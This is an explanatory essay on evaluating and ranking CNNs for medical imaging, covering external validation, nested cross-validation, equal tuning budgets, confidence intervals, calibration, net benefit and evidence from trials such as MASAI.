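External validation means testing a finished model on patient data from a hospital, period or device that its developers did not use. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite drops in performance when models move from one data source to another in chest X-rays, retinal and brain imaging, tissue slides and dermatology. The ranking of the models would not change if they all lost the same number of points.

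Asare tested six networks, all trained on the Kaggle brain tumour dataset, on images from a separately published dataset attributed to a hospital in Bangladesh.

| Model | Validation | Internal test | External test | Change from internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 95.0% | −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4% | 95.0% | 93.1% | −1.9 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.0% | −2.6 |
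| DINOv2-L | 98.5% | 94.8% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6% | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 77.6% | −17.8 |

After correction for multiple tests, no two models differed significantly on the internal test set, but 12 of the 15 pairs did on the external set. Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy would have meant choosing MedSigLIP-448, a foundation model pretrained on medical images, which ranked last on the external set.

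The rank correlation between the models' internal and external test results is only 0.14. It rises to 0.70 without MedSigLIP-448, so that model's large drop in accuracy accounts for most of the disagreement. Asare trained each network once, and MedSigLIP-448 might have scored much better or worse on the external test with another random seed. The significance tests treat every image as independent, so they may overstate how clearly the models differ.

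Of the external dataset's 5,941 images, 72% were near-copies of images in the Kaggle dataset, and Asare removed them before testing. If MedSigLIP-448 had classified 99% of those copies correctly, its accuracy on the full dataset would have been about 93%, compared with 77.6% on the remaining images, and its failure would have been easy to miss. Vangala and colleagues found that 83% of the images in another dataset, which researchers sometimes use for external validation, were already in the Kaggle dataset.

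After removing the overlap, Vangala and colleagues had 559 images from that dataset for external testing. Their nine architectures lost an average of 3 points of balanced accuracy, but some lost more than others. ConvNeXt-T fell from first place to seventh, and ResNet-18 rose from eighth to third. The rank correlation between the internal and external tests is about 0.34. A small hand-designed CNN came last on both tests, and was far behind the others on the internal one.

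Rankings change less on new data when the models differ more in accuracy. Vangala and colleagues also trained six networks on just 253 brain scans, and their balanced accuracies ranged from 65% to 84%. On both of the larger datasets, VGG-16 was still first, ResNet-18 fifth and the hand-designed CNN last. Average performance fell, but the rank correlation with the original test was 0.83 each time. Nearly half of the 253 scans also appear in one of the larger datasets, so the networks may have trained on some of the scans in that test.

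A model that clearly beats another within one collection of data may lose that lead on a different collection. Duong and colleagues' ordinary classifier beat the quantum version by 5.7 points within one collection of tumours. The difference was no longer significant on tumours from the other collection, where both classifiers performed close to chance.

The changes in accuracy across Asare's six models have a standard deviation of 6.6 points, which allows a rough estimate of how often a lead would reverse at a new hospital. If changes there followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, independently of internal accuracy, a 1-point internal lead would reverse 46% of the time and a 10-point lead 14% of the time. MedSigLIP-448 contributes most of the spread, so reversals would be much less likely between models that respond to new scanners in similar ways.

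## How to run a comparison that can support a ranking

Researchers can guard against most of these errors, but only if they plan the comparison before they train anything. For example, they can't make the test set unseen again once they have looked at the test results. The protocol below is for comparing two or more CNNs on one collection of images, with enough patients for a separate test set.

1. Write down the claim, the measure and the smallest difference that matters. A claim about training methods needs repeated training runs, while a claim about finished models does not.
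2. Remove duplicate images, then split by patient, so that all of a patient's images are on the same side. Calculate any preprocessing values, such as mean brightness, from the training images alone.
3. Lock the test set. Ideally, someone who takes no part in the tuning keeps the labels.
4. Choose search ranges for every model, give each model the same tuning budget, and include its default configuration as one of the trials. Select configurations by validation score.
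5. Retrain each selected configuration with several random seeds, and keep every run, including the bad ones.
6. Score all the final models on the test set once, and save each model's result for every patient.
7. Report the difference between the models on the same patients, with a 95% confidence interval.

The smallest difference that matters is a clinical judgement, and it affects how many patients the test needs. If a new CNN is truly 4 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, and exactly one of the two models is correct on 9% of cases, a test on about 440 patients has an 80% chance of showing that the new CNN is better. Having the same chance of showing that it is more than 2 points better takes about 1,700 patients.

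Training each method several times narrows the interval, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. With 1,000 test patients and 9% discordant cases (those that only one method gets right), that choice gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of about 0.95 points. If training runs of each method also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is about 3.3 points with one run per method and 2.2 with five. Fifty runs per method would reduce it only to 1.9.

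### Nested cross-validation, step by step

With a few hundred patients, a separate test set is too small to be much use. Sauer and colleagues conclude that only two designs are certain to keep tuning from leaking into the result: a held-out test set and nested resampling, of which nested cross-validation is the usual form. For two CNNs, five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 configurations, it works like this:

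1. Divide the patients into five outer parts.
2. Set one outer part aside. The other four are the outer training set.
3. Divide the patients in the outer training set into five inner parts.
4. For each CNN and each of its 50 configurations, train five times, each time on four inner parts, and score the model on the fifth. Average the five scores.
5. For each CNN, take the configuration with the best average and retrain it on the whole outer training set.
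6. Score both retrained CNNs on the outer part set aside in step 2, and save the result for every patient.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until each outer part has been set aside once.
8. Compare the two CNNs on the saved results, with a test that allows for the overlap between training sets, such as the Nadeau–Bengio correction.

Step 4 takes 2 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 2,500 training runs, and step 5 adds 2 × 5 = 10. Almost all of the runs are therefore in the inner loop, which is also where the most can be cut.

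| Design | Tuning runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five outer folds, five inner folds | 2,500 | 10 |
| Five outer folds, two inner folds | 1,000 | 10 |
| Five outer folds, one inner validation set | 500 | 10 |
| One test set, one validation set | 100 | 2 |

Sauer and colleagues used two inner folds in their analysis. The inner loop is used only to find a good configuration, so its scores can be less precise than the outer loop's. Training every final model with five seeds instead of one would add just 40 runs.

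Nested cross-validation evaluates the whole search and training procedure, because each outer fold may select a different configuration. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the patients. Nesting also requires an automatic search, because someone who tunes by hand can't repeat the same sequence of guesses for each outer fold. Manually trying different ways to crop or normalise images causes the same problem.

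Tuning sometimes makes an ordinary cross-validated score little or no more optimistic, as Sauer and colleagues found when they used decision trees to predict the daily cost of palliative care. They still advise against relying on that score after tuning, because a researcher can't know in advance how large the bias will be.

### Four meanings of an equal budget

"The same tuning budget" can mean the same number of trials, the same computing time, the same number of trials per hyperparameter, or the same amount of human work. These can lead to different winners. Take four invented networks whose scores follow a bell curve across configurations:

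- The large network averages 86% with a standard deviation of 2 points. It has two hyperparameters, and a trial takes two hours.
- The fast network averages 84.5% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. It also has two hyperparameters, but a trial takes six minutes.
- The flexible network averages 82% with a standard deviation of 4 points. It has ten hyperparameters, and a trial takes an hour.
- The familiar network averages 86.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It has two hyperparameters, and a trial takes an hour. Ready-made software lets a researcher set up 80 trials in a day, compared with 20 for the large and fast networks and 10 for the flexible one.

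The table gives the number of trials each network gets and its expected best score.

| Budget for each network | Large | Fast | Flexible | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials | 20: **89.7%** | 20: 89.2% | 20: 89.5% | 20: 89.3% |
| 20 hours of computing | 10: 89.1% | 200: **91.4%** | 20: 89.5% | 20: 89.3% |
| 10 trials per hyperparameter | 20: 89.7% | 20: 89.2% | 100: **92.0%** | 20: 89.3% |
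| One day of human work | 20: 89.7% | 20: 89.2% | 10: 88.2% | 80: **90.1%** |

Each network ranks first once, and none of the four results is wrong. A hospital group with one graphics processor might care most about computing time, while a company with a large cluster might care more about its engineers' time.

Tuning budgets are most often measured in trials. *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a study of methods for tuning software systems, uses trials because clock time also depends on what else the machine is doing. For models of different sizes, Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial. Huang and colleagues instead gave each of their sixteen methods the same number of hours. Sauer and colleagues allowed 30 trials per hyperparameter, so models with more hyperparameters got more trials.

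The choice matters less if the budget is large enough for every model to stop improving. To find such a budget, *Accuracy Can Lie* ran every method in a pilot, noted the largest budget any of them needed, repeated this with five random seeds and used the highest figure for all methods. A medical study could do the same on its training data. If that takes too much computing, the study can report the trials and computing hours for each model, so that readers can see whether the winner had more of either.

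Human tuning effort is the hardest to equalise because much of it came before the study, when people learned which settings work. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, deal with this by treating the search range as part of the method. They compared optimizers and argue that anyone who proposes one should also publish the ranges to search. Where no ranges existed, they ran a wide random search on several tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted the ranges to those settings. The same approach would work for a CNN architecture if its developers set the ranges without using the comparison data.

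### Reporting a curve instead of one budget

A researcher who has run 50 random trials per model can use the formula of Dodge and colleagues to report the expected best score after one trial, two trials and so on. Plotting these scores shows where one model overtakes another and whether either is still improving after 50 trials.

Lourie and colleagues showed that a curve can mislead without an estimate of its uncertainty. They compared two text classifiers, a simple network and an LSTM (a network that reads words in sequence), using 25 random trials of each. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the formula, but in another sample of the same size it never did.

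They therefore put a confidence band around the curve. They use the trials to compute a lower and an upper limit for the share of configurations that score *v* or less. Raising both limits to the power *k* gives limits for the probability that the best of *k* configurations scores *v* or less.

The upper limit soon becomes useless, because a few trials give little information about rare, excellent configurations. After 25 trials, as many as 11% of configurations could still be better than the best one found, at 95% confidence. In experiments with a language model, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 trials for each point on the curve they wanted to bound at 80% confidence. At that rate, 50 trials are enough to bound about the first eight points, and bounding the first 50 takes more than 300 trials of each model.

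The method assumes independent trials, so it works for random search but not for Bayesian search. The curve also depends on the search range, since a model looks easier to tune if its range contains only good settings. And the curve consists of validation scores, which a small validation set inflates. The curve therefore describes the tuning well, but the final ranking should come from the test set.

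Each model's default score belongs in the report alongside its tuned score, because the gap between them shows how much of the model's lead could come from tuning. Sometimes the default is also the better choice. Lourie and colleagues compared tuning a language model's number of epochs with leaving it at the default of three, and found weak evidence in favour of the default after accounting for the computation used.

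### Many comparisons, and when to report a tie

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 45 must reach p < 0.0011. Holm's correction is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. Running fewer tests helps even more. Comparing one new CNN, named in advance, with four baselines takes only four tests.

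A difference that fails a significance test isn't necessarily a tie, because the test set may just be too small. The confidence interval can distinguish the two. Suppose that the smallest difference that matters is 2 points:

| 95% interval for A's lead | What to report |
|---|---|
| +2.5 to +5.0 points | A is better by enough to matter |
| +0.5 to +3.5 points | A is better, perhaps not by enough to matter |
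| +0.3 to +1.6 points | A is slightly better, a tie for practical purposes |
| −1.2 to +1.5 points | Tie |
| −1.0 to +4.0 points | Undecided |

Showing that two models are tied takes a lot of data. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 9% of cases, the 95% confidence interval for their difference in accuracy fits between −2 and +2 percentage points only with more than about 860 test patients, even when the models score exactly the same. Most small studies that find no significant difference should therefore report an inconclusive result rather than a tie. When a study compares several models, the intervals need the same kind of correction for multiple comparisons as the tests.

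### MedMNIST+: many datasets, one recipe

Testing on many datasets protects against a ranking that holds on only one of them. The largest example here is *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024). MedMNIST+ is a public collection of twelve sets of medical images, from chest X-rays to blood cells, with between 780 and 236,386 images each. The paper compares five CNNs and five vision transformers at four image sizes, with three random seeds. It tests each network after training it in full, after training only its last layer, and without training it, by matching each test image to the most similar training images.

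The table shows average accuracy over the twelve datasets at the largest image size, 224 × 224 pixels. The names in brackets refer to different ways of pretraining the same type of transformer.

| Network | Type | All weights trained | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| VGG16 | CNN | 86.7% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 86.2% | 76.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Transformer | 86.1% | 84.0% |
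| AlexNet | CNN | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | Transformer | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (EVA-02) | Transformer | 84.7% | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (SAM) | Transformer | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (CLIP) | Transformer | 82.8% | 82.2% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | CNN | 82.4% | 77.9% |

Doerrich and colleagues concluded that CNNs do better than transformers when researchers train the whole network, but worse when they train only the last layer. DenseNet-121, which Saboo and colleagues had advised against for pneumonia, came first. However, the last-placed network is also a CNN, and DenseNet-121 led VGG16 by only 0.4 points, less than the typical variation between random seeds.

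Doerrich and colleagues trained all ten networks in the benchmark with the same recipe, which used the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 images and up to 100 epochs with early stopping. They report no hyperparameter search. Their results suggest that this recipe didn't suit every network. The DINO transformer scored slightly higher with only its last layer trained than with all its weights trained, although full training starts from the same weights and can adjust more of them. A lower learning rate might have raised its score with full training. The ranking is therefore useful to someone who plans to use this recipe, but it is weak evidence that CNNs are the better architecture.

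The significance tests treated the twelve datasets as the units and used a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs, so two networks could differ significantly only if one beat the other on every dataset, or on all but the one with the smallest difference. Even so, 20 of the 45 pairs differed significantly, eight of them because of SAM's poor results. But the tests used results averaged over all image sizes and all three ways of using the networks, so they don't test the table's ranking for full training.

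Faults in individual datasets also affect the average. All twelve datasets used the collection's official splits, including DermaMNIST, where Abhishek and colleagues found the same skin lesions in the training and test sets. The breast ultrasound set has only 156 test images but counts as much towards the average as a set with 47,280.

### Challenges with hidden test sets

In a challenge, or competition, the organisers keep the test labels and score every team's entry themselves. This stops teams from choosing a configuration by its test score and ensures that everyone uses the same patients and the same measure. Competitions also reveal overfitting. In one of the eight Kaggle competitions that Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined, teams had to outline collapsed lungs on X-rays. Scores fell from the public test set to the private one by more than the winner's lead over the model at the edge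 of the top 10%.

Luck still affects the final ranking when the test labels are hidden. With 100 entries that each have a true accuracy of 90% and a hidden test set of 1,000 patients, the winner's score will be too high by an average of 2.4 percentage points if the entries' errors are independent, and by about 1.2 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

A challenge does not equalise tuning either. One team may have spent a weekend on its entry and another three months, with many more processors. A winning entry may also combine several networks, extra training data and special augmentation, so its win cannot be attributed to its architecture alone. Organisers could compare architectures more fairly by collecting the code and running an equal hyperparameter search for each entry themselves, though they would have to pay for the computing.

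A model that relies on shortcuts can also score well on a hidden test set if that set comes from the same hospitals as the training data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend holding out several whole datasets instead of part of one.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Several guidelines list what authors should report, and journals can require authors to follow them. The most specific to this field is the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, which Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024) updated to 44 items. The items listed in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* include how the authors assigned data to each set, the level at which the sets are separate (such as patient or image), the intended sample size, training details and how they selected the final model.

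TRIPOD+AI covers clinical prediction models of all kinds, and Sauer and colleagues recommend it to people who apply machine learning. It has items on hyperparameter tuning, data splitting, confidence intervals and the reasons for the sample size. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets minimum criteria for such studies. It builds on STARD 2015, which already included the intended sample size and the precision of the estimates.

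PROBAST+AI instead helps reviewers judge how likely a study is to be biased in its participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains. Its analysis questions cover matters such as sample size and overfitting. QUADAS-C, which is for comparisons between models, includes a question on whether the models were tested on the same patients, according to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*.

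Authors often leave out checklist items. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 brain tumour papers from 2018 to 2021 against the original CLAIM and found that they reported an average of 20 of its 42 items, though many of them predate CLAIM, which appeared in March 2020. A later review of dental X-ray studies, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, found average compliance of 73%, but only one of its studies justified the sample size, few gave estimates of uncertainty, and none tested its model on outside patients. A high total score can therefore hide missing items that are among the most important for a ranking.

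An author can comply fully with the reporting checklists and still compare a carefully tuned CNN with a baseline left at its default settings, as long as the paper reports both. The checklists make unequal tuning easier to spot but don't forbid it. Longer checklists may also discourage authors, a problem that *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* raises about STARD-AI.

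### Objections to the protocol

The most obvious objection to the full nested design is how long it takes. At five minutes per run, its 2,510 runs take about nine days on one graphics processor, which many groups could manage. At two hours per run, they take about seven months. A group without that much computing time can use two inner folds or a single inner validation set, compare fewer models, or train only the last layer, which is much quicker.

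Doerrich and colleagues suggest using smaller images during development to save time, because accuracy rose little between 128 × 128 and 224 × 224 pixels and the order of the models stayed roughly the same. Smaller images may help researchers reject weak models early, but they are less useful for choosing between close ones, since VGG16 led at the two smallest sizes and DenseNet-121 at the two largest. Researchers who lack the resources for even a reduced design can still make a narrower claim, such as that one trained model beat another on the patients tested.

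A second complaint is that equal tuning budgets penalise models with many hyperparameters. Teja S and colleagues measured this for optimizers. With budgets of up to 16 trials, tuning only the main settings gave better average results on all their classification tasks than tuning every setting. With more trials, tuning every setting gave better results on two image datasets. A comparison with ten trials per model can therefore make a CNN with many hyperparameters look worse than it is.

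But people who use that CNN will face the same difficulty, so the penalty is partly justified. The fairest solution is to include the flexible CNN twice, once with all its hyperparameters tuned and once with most of them fixed at values its developers recommend, and to show both curves. The two versions should count as two models in any correction for multiple comparisons.

Very small datasets can't support this protocol. With 60 patients, each of the five outer folds has 12, which leaves 48 for choosing among 50 configurations in the inner loop. If exactly one of two CNNs is correct on 15% of cases, the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy extends about 10 percentage points to either side. No choice of folds or seeds will produce a reliable ranking of models that differ by 2 or 3 points.

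Researchers with very few patients can skip tuning. They can fix one configuration per CNN in advance, based on earlier studies, and run ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which takes ten training runs for two CNNs. Because the configurations don't depend on the data, tuning can't bias the result. The comparison then applies only to those two configurations, and the ranking remains undecided unless the difference is very large. If the researchers publish each patient's result, others can combine these results with data from elsewhere.

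## What an accuracy ranking says about readiness for clinical use

A well-run comparison can show that one CNN classifies a set of stored images more accurately than another. A hospital deciding whether to use the more accurate CNN needs much more information, and an accuracy table contains little of it.

| What a hospital needs to know | What an accuracy table supplies |
|---|---|
| How many cancers the model will miss, and how many false alarms it will raise | Only the total of the two |
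| How often a positive result will be right | Nothing on its own |
| Whether patients with a score of 20% really have a 20% risk | Nothing |
| Whether the model will work on the hospital's own patients and scanners | Little, unless the test images came from a similar hospital |
| Whether doctors will make better decisions with it | Nothing |
| Whether patients will be healthier | Nothing |

### Two models with the same accuracy

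Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show cancer. Model A misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, while model B misses 90 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. Both are right on 900 images, so both are 90% accurate, but A detects 90 of the 100 cancers and B detects 10.

Sensitivity and specificity separate these errors but count every missed cancer equally. Of two models that each miss ten cancers, one may miss small, slow-growing tumours and the other aggressive ones. False alarms also differ in severity, since one may lead to a second look at the image and another to an operation.

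### How often a positive result is right

A doctor with a positive result in hand wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of patients who have it, then

positive predictive value = *p* × sensitivity / [ *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) ].

The table applies this to 10,000 patients and a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

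| Share with the disease | Correct positives | False positives | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The model's accuracy is 90% in every row, but when one patient in a hundred has the disease, eleven of every twelve positive results are false. For half of the positive results to be correct, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%. Research datasets often contain a far higher proportion of patients with the disease than a clinic sees. In Roy Choudhury's test set, for example, 74% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. A model can therefore look much more useful in a paper than it would be in screening.

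### Calibration

Many CNNs return a score between 0 and 1 that doctors may read as a probability. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease occurs, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have it. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a score of 10%, but 40 of them have cancer, a true risk of 20%. If the hospital investigates only patients with a score above 15%, it will not investigate any of those 40.

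Accuracy and AUROC can both be high even when a model's predicted probabilities are wrong. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged, although no patient would then have a predicted probability above 1%.

Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a place where the disease is rarer. Suppose that a pneumonia model is well calibrated on a collection where 74% of children have pneumonia. A score of 50% there means odds of 1 to 1. In a clinic where 10% of children have pneumonia, the odds for the same image become

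1 × (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.74 / 0.26) = 0.039,

which is a risk of about 4%. This assumes that pneumonia looks the same in both places.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using the statistical model ADNEX as their example. The journal version is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than the model's estimates implied.

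Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted the estimates to fit these women's outcomes. Calibration improved, but accuracy got worse. The adjusted probabilities were higher, so more women passed the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. The model detected more of the cancers but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer. A researcher who chose between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one with worse calibration.

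### The threshold and net benefit

The threshold for acting on a score is a medical choice. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. For a patient with probability *q* of disease, treatment is worthwhile if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*H*, which means that *q* must exceed

*t* = *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold *t* is 10%. The ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, who gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician with a 5% threshold would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one with a 40% threshold would accept three for every two cancers treated.

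Net benefit applies the same exchange rate to a model's results. If *n* is the number of patients, then

net benefit = correct positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The next table adds a model C to the two 90% models above, again with 100 cancers in 1,000 images.

| Model | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit, *t* = 10% | Net benefit, *t* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
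| A | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 0.080 | 0.000 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| C | 40 | 45 | 91.5% | 0.055 | 0.015 |

Model C has the highest accuracy, but model A has the highest net benefit, 0.080, if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That net benefit is worth as much as detecting 80 cancers per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. A has a higher net benefit than C as long as a missed cancer is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

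The last column ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does. With *t* = 50%, net benefit equals accuracy minus the share of healthy patients, and that share is the same for every model in the test. Ranking models by accuracy therefore means assuming that a missed cancer and a false alarm do equal harm, which few doctors would accept.

A model should also beat the simple policies of treating everyone and treating no one. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX put 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours in the high-risk group, along with 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Its net benefit was

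414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443,

compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The model would have spared 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. At nine to one, those 20 misses weigh as much as 180 unnecessary operations, so the model comes out ahead by 116. Its accuracy was only 79%, which would look poor in a ranking.

Net benefit depends on a judgement about harm, and patients and doctors will disagree about that judgement, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the disease.

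### From stored images to patients

Even these measures describe a model working alone on images that a hospital has already collected. Further kinds of study are necessary to find out what happens when doctors use it:

1. In a reader study, doctors interpret the same stored images with and without the model. This measures the doctor and the model together. But the doctors know that no patient depends on the answer, and the images usually include far more disease than they would see at work.
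2. In a silent deployment, the model processes new patients' images as they arrive, but no doctor sees the results. The hospital learns how many alerts to expect and whether its scanners and software feed the model correctly.
3. In a prospective study, doctors use the model's results on new patients under a plan that researchers wrote beforehand. Without random assignment, other differences between the groups may explain the results.
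4. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get care with the model, so the groups should differ only by luck in everything else.
5. Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the model, because patients, scanners and software change.

A reader study, which measures how well clinicians perform with a model's help, can rank models differently than a comparison of the models alone. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers. One CNN finds 90, including 6 of the 15 that the radiologist missed. A second CNN finds 80, including 12 of those 15. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark, they find 91 cancers with the first CNN and 97 with the second.

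Monitoring can reveal failures after a program is in wide use. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals had deployed it, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

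A model that guides treatment can harm patients even when its predictions are accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, when treatment would save 30% of them. If doctors stop treating these patients, all of them die and the model appears perfectly accurate. The problem is greatest for models that predict outcomes. It is milder in diagnosis, where patients with negative results get no further tests, so nobody records the cancers that the model missed.

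Few models had been tested on anything but stored images when Nagendran and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. They found 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images. Nine were prospective, and only six tested the model in a real clinical setting. The median study compared the model with just four experts. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers said the model did at least as well as clinicians, but they called for prospective studies or trials in only 31 of the 81 papers. Nagendran and colleagues also found ten randomised trials, two of which had published results.

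A later review, reported by MedTech Dive, found 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care. None met every item of CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for such trials, and 38 fell short in handling poor-quality input data and analysing the model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a more recent review, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors read images is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

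Researchers can publish many papers on a problem without any of them being useful. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of 62 studies of machine learning for COVID-19 that found none with potential for clinical use.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested Transpara, a commercial program that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as based on a CNN. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

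*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers excluded 19 women from the analysis. The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

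| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A model that only finds more harmless tumours would raise the detection rate without reducing interval cancers.

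The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the confidence interval excluded an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The result does not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also includes no difference and an increase of up to 18% (p = 0.41).

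Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 points. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If the AI group had had the same interval cancer rate as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two thirds of the rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and some of those additional cancers might never have caused harm.

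The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the gain is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because if the program found dangerous cancers early, the next round should find fewer of them. The trial's lead researcher, Kristina Lång, also called for studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness, as Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* reported.

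The clearest benefit was a 44% drop in the radiologists' workload, which no ranking of CNNs on stored images could have measured. That drop would be valuable to a screening service short of radiologists even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Why MASAI tested a workflow

The MASAI trial compared two ways of running a screening service. In the AI group, one version of one program marked the images, a rule determined which mammograms needed two readers, and Swedish radiologists could ignore the marks. The trial can't show how much each part contributed. It also tested no other CNN, so one with higher accuracy on stored mammograms might have done better or worse in the same workflow.

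In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the same type of software acted as an independent third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. In this role, the program could add cancers for discussion but could not reduce the number of first readings, so the best threshold could differ from MASAI's.

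A trial large enough to rank two good programs is hardly feasible. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 is statistically significant. Trials are also slow. MASAI's main result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, which is long enough for a manufacturer to update its software several times.

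### What regulators ask for

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through a pathway called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October 2026 that finishing it was a priority for the next twelve months. The draft is not binding, but it addresses many of the problems with accuracy rankings. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers:

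- give a confidence interval with every performance estimate;
- keep test data away from the people who develop the model;
- test on patients from sites that did not supply development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate;
- report performance separately by patient characteristics, site and equipment;
- describe the training hyperparameters, how they divided the development data, and how they chose any threshold.

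The draft uses "validation" for the final test of a device and "tuning" for the stage that researchers usually call validation. A "validation set" in a regulatory document may therefore be what researchers call a test set.

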